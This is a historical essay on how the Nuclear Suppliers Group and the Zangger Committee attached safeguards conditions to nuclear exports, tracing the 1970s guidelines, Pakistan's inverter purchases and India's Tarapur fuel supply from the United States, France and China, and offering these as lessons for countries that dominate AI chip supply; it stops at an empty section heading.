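# Nuclear Suppliers Group export conditions, the 2008 exemption for India, and lessons for AI chip suppliers

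## How nuclear suppliers attach conditions to exports

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is an informal group of 48 governments that export nuclear material, equipment and technology. They agree on conditions that a buyer must meet before any of them will sell. The most important condition, in place since 1992, is that most buyers must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all of their peaceful nuclear activity to check whether the material stays in peaceful use. In September 2008 the group lifted that condition for India, which had tested nuclear weapons and had never joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

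The episode has drawn interest outside the nuclear field because a few countries also dominate the supply of AI chips, the advanced processors used to train and run large AI models. If those countries joined a treaty on AI and others stayed out, they would have to decide whether to sell to the outsiders and on what terms, a decision nuclear exporters have been arguing over for fifty years.

### Why a power reactor matters for weapons

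The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is usually getting the material for it, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A civil nuclear programme brings a country part of the way to producing both.

Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238. Only about 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, mostly in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts outward. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while a bomb typically takes about 90%, and the same kind of centrifuge can produce both. Most of the separating work goes into the first few per cent, so a country with a stock of ordinary reactor fuel and a centrifuge plant has less than half the work left to make weapons material.

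While fuel burns in a reactor, some of its uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The spent fuel contains this plutonium mixed with leftover uranium and intensely radioactive waste. Nobody can make a bomb from this mixture until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel in acid and chemically separates the plutonium. Because plutonium can also be used as reactor fuel, a government can give a civilian reason for building such a plant.

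Some reactors can run on unenriched uranium if heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) slows the neutrons. Exporters therefore control heavy water alongside reactors and uranium, even though it is harmless in itself. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor from Canada with heavy water from the United States (Reitmann 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*).

This was already known in 1974. The IAEA's safeguards rules from the 1960s, which the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints, described peaceful nuclear technology as "closely coupled" with the production of weapons material. A supplier that sells peaceful technology cannot be sure of withholding the means to produce weapons material, but it can ask to see what becomes of the goods.

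### The treaty's condition, and a country with two reactors

Article III.2 of the NPT makes that request legally binding. Each party promises not to provide nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material comes under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and monitoring the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The operator declares what material it has, and inspectors count it, seal it, film it and later recount it. Inspectors can discover that material is missing but have no power to stop anyone from taking it.

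The requirement applies to the material rather than the country. This distinction matters mainly for buyers outside the treaty, because non-nuclear-weapon parties accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material when they join. In a working paper, the Zangger Committee (2026), a group of exporting states that interprets the article, says the article is significant mainly for exports to outsiders, since they may have accepted no other non-proliferation obligation.

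Suppose a country outside the NPT has built one reactor itself and wants to buy a second from abroad. The seller asks for item-specific safeguards, which cover the supplied item and whatever is made with it, and the buyer agrees. Inspectors record every fuel rod that enters the new reactor and track the plutonium in its spent fuel wherever it goes, but they never visit the old reactor. The country can reprocess the old reactor's spent fuel and use the plutonium in bombs without breaking any promise.

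The purchase may even help the weapons programme. If the country has little uranium, foreign fuel for the new reactor leaves more domestic uranium for the old one. Engineers trained at the inspected site can also move to the weapons programme. Article III.2 therefore helps by keeping the exported goods out of bombs, but it leaves the outsider free to run an uninspected programme alongside them. The outsider also gets the reactor while giving inspectors less access than a treaty party would have to.

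Full-scope safeguards cover all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, present and future. Before the sale, the buyer must therefore agree to inspections of its existing reactor and reprocessing plant, and of any nuclear facility it builds later, as well as the reactor it is buying. It has to choose between importing the reactor and keeping an uninspected source of plutonium. The pressure to accept inspections depends on how badly it wants the reactor and whether another supplier will sell one without requiring these safeguards.

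Very few states are in the position of the imagined buyer. In 2024 the IAEA applied item-specific safeguards in three states, India, Israel and Pakistan, and its conclusions for them covered only the items under those agreements. The contrast with other states is easy to overstate, however. Full-scope safeguards legally cover all nuclear material, but inspectors start from what the government declares, which would not include a hidden plant. For 61 states, the agency could conclude for 2024 only that the declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared.

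### The 1967 line

Both the treaty's condition and the NSG's stricter one apply to sales to a "non-nuclear-weapon state", but a country can have nuclear weapons and still count as one. Article IX.3 of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in the official text from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, which first tested a device a little over two years before the cutoff.

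India missed the date by seven years, so it is legally a non-nuclear-weapon state even though it has weapons, and no later test can change that. It could join the NPT only in that class, which would mean giving up its weapons and opening all its nuclear facilities to inspection. Pakistan is in the same position. The NSG's official description of itself, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), attributes the nuclear tests that India and Pakistan conducted in May 1998 to "two non-nuclear weapons states".

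A fixed date makes sense because a moving one would have rewarded every new test with a better legal status. Indian governments have long called the result discriminatory, and it does affect exports. A supplier that follows the NSG's rule can sell China a reactor while China keeps military facilities closed to inspection, but it needs an exemption to sell India one on the same terms.

### The Zangger Committee

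The treaty did not define which pumps, tubes or vessels were "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, so an exporter that read the phrase loosely would win orders from one that read it strictly. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on a common interpretation, on what the Zangger Committee still describes as "a basis of fair commercial competition".

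The committee produced a list of items and a set of conditions for selling them to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty. It is called the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers the need for safeguards. The buyer must promise not to use the material for explosives, must accept IAEA safeguards on what it receives and on the material that passes through the facility where it is used, and may re-export only to states that accept safeguards on the item. Members also agreed to tell one another in confidence each April what they had sold to states outside the treaty. According to the committee's own history, in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), these understandings have "no status in international law". Each government declares that it will apply them through its own export laws.

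The committee still exists, with 39 members, all of them NPT parties. Much of its work is maintaining the list. In November 2025, it clarified that the list covers heavy water only when it is for use in a reactor. As in 1974, the committee requires countries outside the NPT to accept safeguards only on the exported item. All 39 members also take part in the NSG, where they have agreed to demand a higher standard, full-scope safeguards. The committee's condition is its members' reading of a treaty obligation, while the NSG's rests on voluntary guidelines and a political endorsement from the NPT parties in 1995.

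### How the NSG works now

The NSG began in 1975, after the Indian test. One reason for a second body was that France, a major supplier, had not joined the NPT and so did not sit on the Zangger Committee. The NSG could also go beyond the treaty, and its chair still explains the group's purpose this way. Argentina's ambassador, speaking on the chair's behalf at the NPT Review Conference in New York in May 2026, pointed out that Article III.2 covers neither technology, such as reactor design information, nor dual-use items, which are goods with ordinary industrial uses that can also serve a weapons programme (Tropepi, 2026, *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*). The NSG's guidelines cover both.

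The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines come in two parts, each with its own control list. Part 1 covers the trigger list, and a supplier should not authorise a sale under it unless the buyer meets its conditions. The buyer's government must give formal assurances that it will rule out explosive use, protect the material against theft, and accept limits on passing the goods to third countries. A non-nuclear-weapon state must also have full-scope safeguards. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology have further conditions, including an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

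Part 2 covers dual-use items like valves and lasers, which factories everywhere buy, so such conditions would be unworkable. Reitmann explains that governments instead weigh the risk of each sale. They ask whether the item suits its declared use, whether the buyer has a history of clandestine purchasing, and whether the buyer's country has export controls that could prevent diversion.

A German firm that wants to export a reactor coolant pump applies to the German government for a licence. Officials check the pump against the trigger list, obtain the assurances from the buyer's government, confirm that the buyer has the required safeguards, and satisfy themselves that the sale would not contribute to the spread of weapons. Germany then makes the decision itself, because neither the NSG nor other governments vote on individual sales. For dual-use goods, governments also notify each other of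 refusals, and a government must consult the one that refused a sale before approving it.

Tropepi called the guidelines voluntary, and the group has no secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna circulates the papers, the United States runs the information-sharing system, and Germany hosts the website. Nobody verifies that participating governments apply the rules correctly, and there are no penalties for those that do not, though the others can ask for consultations and complain. Governments also choose when to adopt small updates to the lists. According to slides that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) showed at the conference, they may do so every year or wait for the IAEA's official publication every third year.

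The one hard rule is consensus, meaning all 48 participating governments must agree to change the guidelines or admit a new participant. Any one of them can therefore block a proposal to relax an existing condition, but the rule doesn't stop a government from interpreting that condition loosely when a contract is at stake. Reitmann warns that buyers can then "shop around" among exporters until one agrees. He adds that participating governments share less information than they used to because relations between several of them have soured, so the others may not notice when one interprets a condition loosely.

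### Is it a cartel?

Many buyers have viewed the arrangement less favorably. Strulak (1993) writes in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* that some Third World countries called the early NSG, nicknamed the "London Club", a cartel and accused it of discriminatory political and commercial motives. Strulak, who had chaired the group's 1992 meeting, was hardly neutral, but the grievance was easy to understand because sellers met behind closed doors and set terms for buyers who had no seat. In its own account, which the IAEA circulated in 2026, the group acknowledges that outsiders have made this complaint and says it understands their concern.

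A common export condition works differently from a common price. When oil exporters form a cartel, they agree to pump less, which raises the price of each barrel and moves money from buyers to sellers. The NSG sets no prices or quotas and does not divide up customers, so two reactor builders can still compete on cost and credit. The buyer must also give inspectors access, which earns the seller nothing and may lose it the order. A buyer that meets the condition once can then shop among all the suppliers, while a cartel's customers can do nothing to avoid its price.

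The two arrangements do share a weakness, which is that members are tempted to undercut one another. A member of a price cartel can sell a little cheaper than the rest, and a nuclear supplier can attract buyers by inspecting a little less. Strulak defends the common rule on these grounds, saying that it harmonises the terms "so as that no supplier would have an unfair advantage". He also blames commercial interest for some suppliers' refusal, through the 1980s, to go beyond the conditions they had agreed in 1977. This counts against the cartel charge, at least on inspection, because suppliers would not have needed so much persuasion to accept a rule that made them richer.

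The charge is stronger against the special restraint on enrichment and reprocessing. A country that cannot buy enrichment technology has to develop its own or keep buying enriched fuel from countries that have it. The danger of spreading this technology is real, but whatever the motive for the restraint, it keeps possible competitors out of a market where several NSG countries have firms.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group replies to critics that its guidelines also apply to its own participants, most of which are major importers of nuclear items, and that almost all refusals have concerned countries with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. Outsiders cannot easily check the second claim, because the group keeps its exchanges on refusals confidential. Reitmann offers some independent support, having found no evidence of unnecessary harm to peaceful trade in two UN reviews from 2022. He also notes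 that in the same year export controls of every kind covered 2% of the European Union's exports and led to the refusal of 0.04%. These figures make it unlikely that export controls hold back the trade of developing countries in general. They don't show how much the controls harm the few states that refuse full inspection, which by the group's own account receive nearly all the refusals.

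## The 1970s guidelines: agreement without full-scope safeguards

On 18 May 1974 India tested a nuclear device, which it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based largely on British government files, attributes the lack of safeguards partly to the fact that the two countries made the deal before the IAEA existed. The American heavy water in the reactor was no better safeguarded. That June Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, admitted to his Canadian counterpart that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), a guide to the US records.

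Kissinger had been dismissive of the NPT until then. At a staff meeting on 2 August, he decided to bring the main exporters together. He explained that any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States, so he was reluctant to have Americans "charging around the world, like Don Quixote" on everyone's behalf. His advisers proposed either a large public conference or a quiet meeting of the countries with the most advanced nuclear industries. He chose the quiet meeting, and the United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany.

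### Why France had to be there

France was a major exporter with nuclear weapons, and it had refused to sign the NPT. Two months before the Indian test, a committee of American officials recognized that other suppliers might ignore the Zangger Committee's rules if they expected France to sell the same goods without safeguards to countries outside the treaty. After the test, West Germany said it would attend a suppliers' conference only if all the key suppliers did, and American officials thought Japan was unlikely to come without France. A conference without France would probably have had four members, leaving three large exporters, France, West Germany and Japan, free to take any order the four turned down.

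President Ford raised the idea with President Giscard d'Estaing in December 1974. Giscard was willing to keep talking but repeated that France would not join the NPT, according to an archive's summary of their meeting, *Memorandum of Conversation* (2023). French diplomats feared that developing countries would accuse France of joining a "cartel", and that the other suppliers would isolate it and make it look like a renegade. The French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, asked for assurances that the group would decide by consensus, leave signed contracts alone and keep its meetings confidential. Kissinger gave all three assurances in April 1975, a few days before the group first met in London. The assurance about contracts mattered a good deal to France, which was then arranging to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea.

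French officials had predicted that the talks would produce only "the least common denominator". George Vest, who handled the negotiations for the State Department, conceded that this was "the nature of such activities".

### Bargaining over full-scope safeguards

The American note inviting the other suppliers set out five aims, which Stewart reproduces. Suppliers would cooperate with non-nuclear-weapon states only under agreements on peaceful use. IAEA safeguards would cover whatever they supplied and the nuclear material produced with it. Suppliers would show special restraint over weapons-grade material and over enrichment and reprocessing technology, and would require buyers to protect their facilities physically. They might also set stringent conditions on nuclear exports to regions where these could add to the risk of conflict.

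In this scheme, full-scope safeguards were part of the special restraint. A country would have to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection if it wanted to import an enrichment or reprocessing plant, but not if it wanted only a power reactor. Canada, which had supplied the reactor that made the Indian plutonium, wanted the condition on every sale.

At the first meeting the seven governments agreed on most of the American aims without much trouble, but not all. In *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal*, the two White House national security staff members told Kissinger that France would not make enrichment and reprocessing sales depend on full-scope safeguards, and that West Germany generally sided with France. The other governments, whatever they thought of the idea, "would not agree to conditions more stringent than the French will accept". Their caution made commercial sense,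 because a supplier that demanded full inspection while France did not would lose the order, and the buyer would get its plant anyway.

By July 1975, British officials had concluded that four of the seven suppliers favoured full-scope safeguards and that two more would accept them if France did, so French agreement would have settled the question. American officials saw West Germany as more of an opponent in its own right. France remained firmly opposed to full-scope safeguards.

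France objected to full-scope safeguards on principle. It regarded the NPT as discriminatory and had not joined, and its diplomats said the safeguards were "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" on other countries that had stayed out. That description was accurate, because a country that had never signed the treaty would have to accept its inspections to buy a reactor. French officials were willing to harmonise export rules so that no supplier could win business by setting looser conditions. But they did not want permanent institutions or anything like CoCom, the Western committee that vetted exports to the Soviet bloc.

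In August Britain tried to get round the objection with a rule that officials called "contamination". If a country burned imported reactor fuel and sent the spent fuel to a reprocessing plant it had built itself, the plant would come under safeguards because safeguarded material had passed through it. Inspection would spread with the material from one facility to the next. A determined buyer could still have kept an old reactor closed to inspectors by keeping imported material away from it and from the plant that served it, but running two separate sets of facilities would have been expensive.

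The proposal was partly a tactic. According to a letter that Stewart quotes, the hope was that the French, once they saw what contamination implied, would dislike it nearly as much as full-scope safeguards and settle for something in between. (Stewart attributes the words to the Americans, but his footnote cites a letter between British diplomats.) In September the French redefined contamination, proposing a "traditional interpretation" that put safeguards on material produced in exported facilities. They said this would be "the practical equivalent" of what Canada wanted. It was far from equivalent, because an outsider could still have run a home-built reactor and reprocessing plant without inspectors in either.

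American officials considered pressing the other suppliers to require full-scope safeguards. In a second memorandum, written before the September meeting, Elliott and Lodal judged that the United States could probably isolate France and West Germany but not change their positions, because neither depended enough on American nuclear exports. France wanted some favours, including easier approval for selling reactors to the Soviet Union, but the Americans had already promised to be sympathetic about these in return for French attendance. They had also promised not to isolate France. A fight might end the talks, so Elliott and Lodal recommended safeguards on supplied items only, and Kissinger initialled his approval. Canada gave way soon afterwards. Its prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, complained to Kissinger over lunch in October about the role of "crass business interests".

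### What the guidelines required

The seven governments agreed on a text in November 1975. Eight more joined the group over the next two years, and the IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978. State Department officials had hesitated to make them public, partly because readers would see that the guidelines did not require full-scope safeguards, but they wanted to answer the charge that the group was a secret cartel.

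The guidelines, published in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978), covered sales to any non-nuclear-weapon state, whether or not it belonged to the NPT. Buyers had to give assurances on theft and resale much like today's. They also had to rule out use in "any nuclear explosive device", which prohibited another "peaceful" explosion like India's in 1974. But they had to accept IAEA safeguards only on the trigger-list items they received. A country that imported an enrichment plant also had to agree not to enrich uranium above 20% without the supplier's consent.

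The guidelines were stricter about copies of imported plants. If a country imported a centrifuge plant and then started up another within twenty years, the suppliers would presume that the second plant used the imported technology, and the buyer could not dispute this. The second plant would then come under safeguards as well. This rule extended inspections well beyond the exported goods and addressed the most obvious way around item-specific safeguards on sensitive technology. But it applied only if someone had sold the technology, so it did not cover a country that stole it.

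The suppliers promised only to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. *Memorandum From David Elliott and John Marcum* warned the White House early in 1976 that this promise would not have prevented West Germany's agreement to supply such technology to Brazil. Elliott and Marcum thought the talks had nonetheless changed some minds, and reported that France had apparently decided to stop exporting reprocessing technology. But France still had a deal with Pakistan, and in March 1976 Sauvagnargues told Kissinger that this sale was in keeping with the London principles, according to the State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976). The wording of the guidelines gave him a reasonable argument. France eventually canceled the sale, but after pressure from the United States in private talks.

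The guidelines did not require full-scope safeguards or cover dual-use goods. They also did not provide for regular meetings or a system for warning other suppliers about suspicious orders. Under paragraph 5, suppliers would merely "jointly reconsider" their safeguards requirements "whenever appropriate", and paragraph 16 required unanimous consent for any resulting change.

A group that needs its most reluctant supplier has to accept that supplier's terms, and the unanimity rule made these terms hard to change later. The Americans may still have been right to accept them. Without France, West Germany and Japan, a stricter rule would have bound only four of the seven exporters, and countries without full-scope safeguards could have bought from the other three. The compromise at least stopped any of the seven from offering a reactor with no safeguards at all, as Canada had done with CIRUS.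 But the suppliers gave up the chance to make those countries choose between nuclear imports and an uninspected programme.

Suppliers that wanted to require full-scope safeguards had to do so on their own, and accepted the risk of losing orders to less strict competitors. Poland and Czechoslovakia stated in letters attached to the published guidelines that they would sell only to countries with such safeguards, and the Soviet Union promised to keep pressing for the rule. Canada had required full-scope safeguards since 1976, and the United States wrote the requirement into law in 1978.

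### Why the group stopped meeting

The suppliers held their last full meeting of the decade on 20 and 21 September 1977. They did not meet again until March 1991, in The Hague.

Stewart blames the French veto and a change of priorities in Washington for the failure to require full-scope safeguards. President Carter, who took office in January 1977, cared above all about stopping the spread of reprocessing. His administration proposed an international study of reactors and fuel cycles, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, hoping to persuade other countries that they could do without reprocessing. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of non-proliferation policy, later told Stewart that the study had pushed full-scope safeguards aside. The study ended in the early 1980s without finding a technical fix for proliferation.

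According to the National Security Archive, Carter's diplomats lobbied for full-scope safeguards in 1977, which Kissinger had declined to do. France and West Germany still refused, and French officials talked of leaving the group, saying it had "fully achieved" its objectives. The Americans therefore seem to have turned elsewhere because they had failed, not because they lacked interest. As late as March 1978, they were proposing to put dual-use goods on the group's agenda.

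In May 1978 the French gave British officials a further reason not to meet, which was that another meeting would revive developing countries' suspicion that the suppliers were ganging up on them. They said they would not block a meeting if everyone else wanted one, but by late June they were resisting any further meetings. Nye had foreseen some of this in September 1977, when he warned that publishing the guidelines would allow France to argue that the work was done.

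Strulak, who attended the London meetings in the 1970s, blames the long gap on suppliers that had a commercial interest in keeping the 1977 conditions. He does not blame the Cold War, because governments from both East and West tried to revive the group. Attempts in the mid-1980s to start discussing full-scope safeguards also failed. Strulak names no governments and presents his explanation as an opinion.

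The suppliers' conduct suggests that each account fits a different country. France gave up a reprocessing sale to Pakistan while still refusing full-scope safeguards, which is hard to explain if it cared only about orders. West Germany had joined the NPT in 1975, so it could not share the French objection to the treaty. It still opposed full-scope safeguards in 1977, when it had its deal with Brazil to protect, and did not adopt them for its own exports until 1990. It could have adopted them earlier despite the French veto, as Canada did, so commercial interest is the more likely motive in its case.

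Stewart's documents explain well why the meetings stopped in 1978, but they explain less well why the group stayed dormant for ten years after Carter left office in January 1981. France's position, which changed only in 1991, accounts for the deadlock over full-scope safeguards, but it does not explain why the suppliers could not meet about anything else. Strulak's suspicion that some of them were content with the existing rules is a more persuasive explanation for that.

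In the meantime, twelve more states adopted the guidelines, and governments went on applying them through their own export laws. But nobody updated the group's trigger list. The Zangger Committee kept revising its own, adding detail on centrifuges and reprocessing equipment. By 1990 its list was better than the group's, although its safeguards condition was weaker.

### Pakistan's inverters

Pakistan's centrifuge programme relied on the kinds of goods that the guidelines did not cover. A. Q. Khan stole designs from URENCO, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, and returned to Pakistan in 1975 to run the programme. His buyers ordered parts from European firms, including some that supplied URENCO, rather than trying to import a finished plant, which would have been subject to safeguards.

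The parts included inverters, which control the speed of a motor by changing the frequency of its electric current. Factories use them widely, but a centrifuge needs an unusually high frequency. In 1976 the British government learned that Pakistan wanted to buy some from Emerson, a firm with a plant in Swindon, supposedly for an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. Officials suspected they were for a centrifuge plant. They found no power in British law to stop the sale and did nothing, as they admitted in a paper they gave the Americans two years later, when Pakistan had asked Emerson for more. Locke (1978) passed the paper to Nye with a note, *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*, and thought inverters might fall within the spirit of the trigger list if not its letter.

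The group was still meeting in 1976, with Britain in the chair, so the missing meetings explain only part of this. That year Britain also lacked a domestic law, and an agreement among suppliers that would have given it a reason to pass one. A British official later explained why such an agreement was difficult. Treating every order for dual-use goods as suspect would punish ordinary exporters, but if the government trusted what buyers said, some of the goods would end up in weapons programmes.

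Even in 1978 the government moved slowly. In July the Trade Secretary, Edmund Dell, told Parliament that Emerson would have needed a licence only if inverters had been on the control list (Hansard, *HC Deb 26 July 1978 vol 954 c787W*, 1978). A shipment left the port of Tilbury in August. In October Dell wrote to the Foreign Secretary that he still doubted export controls would work but could see no other way to stop the rest of the order. The ban took effect on 9 November and covered inverters with an output of 600 to 2,000 hertz. Frank Allaun, the MP who had pursued the matter, said that a third of the order had gone to Pakistan by then (Hansard, *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W*, 1979).

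A British ban would achieve little if Pakistan could place the same order in Germany or Switzerland. According to an official note summarised in *Pages 99-105 from FCO 372113* (2023), Britain also had to protect its manufacturer from losing the business to a foreign one. Diplomats therefore approached five governments whose firms were thought to make inverters, then six whose firms might. Sweden was reluctant to control goods that were not on the trigger list, and a West German diplomat called his country's controls "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already bought a lot there.

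Stewart believes that a functioning group would have been the natural place to do this work, and that without one the controls came piecemeal. He also shows that Britain might have avoided the group even if it had been meeting, because the Soviet Union was a member and British officials feared that Moscow would use the information to win favour with Pakistan. France, too, preferred informal contacts. The group would have been most useful earlier, if it had agreed on a dual-use list before anyone had a particular customer in mind. Governments could then have refused the inverters under a general rule, without sharing intelligence about Pakistan with a rival.

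The Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* reports that the United States sent about 300 diplomatic protests of its own over the next three years. The protests blocked centrifuge rotors from Switzerland and, after the first thousand had got through, metal bellows from France. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated in 1981 that tighter controls had set back Pakistan's enrichment programme by two years. The agency had helped write the protests, so it was judging its own work, but the estimate is plausible because Pakistan had to make some of what it could no longer buy. The controls did not stop the programme, and Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

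## Fuel for Tarapur: India finds other suppliers

General Electric built the two reactors of the Tarapur Atomic Power Station, about 100 km north of Bombay, and they started up in 1969. They ran on enriched uranium, which India could not yet make. India bought the fuel first from the United States and later from France, China and Russia, without ever accepting full-scope safeguards in return.

### A thirty-year promise

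In August 1963 the United States agreed to sell India all the enriched uranium Tarapur needed for thirty years, up to a net total of 14,500 kg of uranium-235. India promised to run the station only on this fuel and on material produced from it. The agreement, reprinted in the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971), gave American inspectors access to the station, and the IAEA took over the inspections in 1971. The safeguards were item-specific, covering the reactors, their fuel and the plutonium that formed in it.

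India was uneasy about accepting even these safeguards. According to the agreement, it accepted them on the reactors only because the reactors would burn nothing but American fuel. If the Americans stopped supplying that fuel, India could therefore argue that it no longer had to admit inspectors. The safeguards would in any case expire with the agreement in October 1993. Until then, India could reprocess the spent fuel at home only after both governments had determined that safeguards would work at the reprocessing plant.

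The plutonium for the 1974 test came from CIRUS, so India had not broken its promises about Tarapur. The United States kept sending fuel, but more slowly. P. V. Narasimha Rao, then India's foreign minister, blamed the delays on procedural changes that Washington made in 1975, according to the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981), a record of debate in parliament's lower house.

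### The 1978 Act and two licences

President Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act on 10 March 1978. The Act left existing agreements in place but changed the conditions for the export licence that every shipment of fuel needed. After a two-year grace period, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which issues these licences, would have to refuse fuel to any non-nuclear-weapon state without full-scope safeguards. The President could override a refusal, and Congress then had 60 days of session to overturn his decision.

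India replied that a law passed in 1978 could not alter an agreement made in 1963. The wording of the agreement helped India's case, because the article on equipment made exports subject to American laws and licence requirements, but the article on fuel contained no such phrase.

Carter first used his power to override within seven weeks, sending a shipment to Tarapur by executive order (Carter 1978, *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*). His administration hoped that India's new prime minister, Morarji Desai, would accept full-scope safeguards. The historian Sarkar (2019) judges in *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"* that Carter's visit to India was a public relations success that achieved little of substance.

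Two more applications fully tested the law. Each was for 19,858.8 kg of uranium enriched to at most 2.7%, according to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1980). The State Department argued that both fell within the grace period, because India's agent had filed them before 10 September 1979 and had reasonably planned for the first shipments to occur before 10 March 1980. The NRC objected in its legal analysis that the department had supported this with only a one-sentence assertion. On 16 May 1980 the commission declined to issue the licences.

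A month later Carter overruled it and authorised the export of all 39,718 kg. Carter (1980), in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, said that he was not making an exception to the Act, since he also thought the applications fell within the grace period. His main reasons concerned the consequences of withholding the fuel. India might claim that the United States had broken the agreement and that India was therefore free to reprocess the fuel already delivered. Continued supply would keep inspectors at Tarapur and keep the two governments talking. Carter also wanted good relations with India after the revolution in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

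His critics made their case at hearings recorded in the U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980). Senator Abraham Ribicoff pointed out that two earlier U.S. concessions had produced no progress. The United States had not protested when India used American heavy water for the 1974 test, and it had shipped more fuel in March 1979. Senator John Glenn said that if the United States sent this shipment, it would find it extremely difficult to refuse fuel to any other country.

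Henry Rowen, a professor at Stanford, was more worried about the spent fuel at Tarapur, which contained over 1,000 kg of plutonium. By the IAEA's rule of thumb of 8 kg per weapon, that would be enough for more than a hundred bombs. Rowen called the plutonium "a kind of hostage", because India was in effect telling the Americans to keep supplying fuel or lose their say over the plutonium. He added that supplying fuel would preserve that say for only thirteen years, because the agreement ran out in 1993 and India could then do what it liked with the plutonium.

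Congress could stop the shipment only if both houses voted against it, as the Indian news site ThePrint explains. The House voted against it in September, but the Senate narrowly backed the President on 24 September, and the White House welcomed the result as bipartisan (Carter 1980, *Shipment of Nuclear Fuel to India*).

India did not get much from Carter's victory. It had received one of the two shipments, about 20 tonnes, by April 1981 and was still waiting for the other in October 1982. According to Rao, the administration had promised Congress that the Act would apply to all later shipments. When Indian officials came to Washington in April 1981 to ask for assurances about future supplies, the Americans suggested ending the agreement amicably. Rao told the Lok Sabha that Tarapur would keep running whatever happened and that India would not sign the NPT.

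### France takes over

Ending the agreement would have led India to claim the right to reprocess the fuel, the problem Carter had tried to avoid. In July 1982 the United States proposed that France supply the fuel instead, with the 1963 agreement and the 1971 safeguards otherwise unchanged.

France could supply the fuel without breaking any rule. The 1978 guidelines required only safeguards on the fuel, which Tarapur already had. In Rao's words, France was not "shackled" by a law like the American one.

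The arrangement nearly failed that autumn over safeguards. France was willing to let India reprocess the fuel but wanted some kind of safeguards to continue after the agreement expired in 1993, as the United States had wanted. Rao told the upper house on 8 October that India would not accept this, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear Fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982). Piloo Mody, an opposition member, thought the search childish. He said there was "almost no place in the world" where India could get the fuel on the 1963 terms, and he urged the government to make its own.

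He was soon proved wrong. India and the United States amended the 1963 agreement by an exchange of notes on 30 November, and the first French fuel arrived in May 1983. *Making A Mess*, an Indian newspaper editorial in the Girilal Jain Archive, criticized the government for releasing the Americans from their obligation without first making them concede India's right to reprocess.

This was substitution, in which another seller replaces a denied supply, and the United States arranged it after denying the fuel itself. The United States complied with its own law, kept inspectors at Tarapur and gave India no reason to renounce the agreement. But it gave up whatever pressure the threat of a fuel shortage had put on India to open its other facilities. The arrangement made sense if protecting the plutonium at Tarapur mattered more than changing India's policy, and by 1982 a change looked unlikely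 anyway.

### China, and the inspections India kept

France changed its policy in the early 1990s, when the suppliers agreed to require full-scope safeguards. It let its deliveries to Tarapur end when the 1963 agreement expired. Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reported that France might extend the deliveries if India signed the NPT. Some Indian officials saw this as a ploy to make India join the treaty, and India again refused to sign.

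The agreement expired on 24 October 1993, the date Rowen had cited, and the safeguards expired with it. India could then have withdrawn the spent fuel from inspection, but it had written to the IAEA in August offering to keep the safeguards voluntarily. After two temporary extensions, a new agreement took effect on 1 March 1994 (IAEA, *Accord avec le Gouvernement indien relatif à l'application de garanties*, 1994). India also told the agency that it planned to reprocess the spent fuel and use the plutonium, mixed with uranium, as fuel at Tarapur.

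Rowen was therefore right about India's legal position but wrong about how it would use its freedom. India probably chose differently because it still wanted foreign fuel, which nobody could lawfully sell to an uninspected station. In August 1994 India asked the IAEA to extend the new agreement to fuel that any other state might supply for Tarapur on condition of safeguards. The IAEA's *Acuerdo concertado con el Gobierno de la India* (1994) sets out the change, which took effect on 12 September.

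The first Chinese fuel arrived four months later, in January 1995, according to *India Nuclear Milestones*, a chronology by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks weapons programmes. China had joined the NPT but not yet the NSG, so it could lawfully sell the fuel with item-specific safeguards alone.

### Russia and the safety exception

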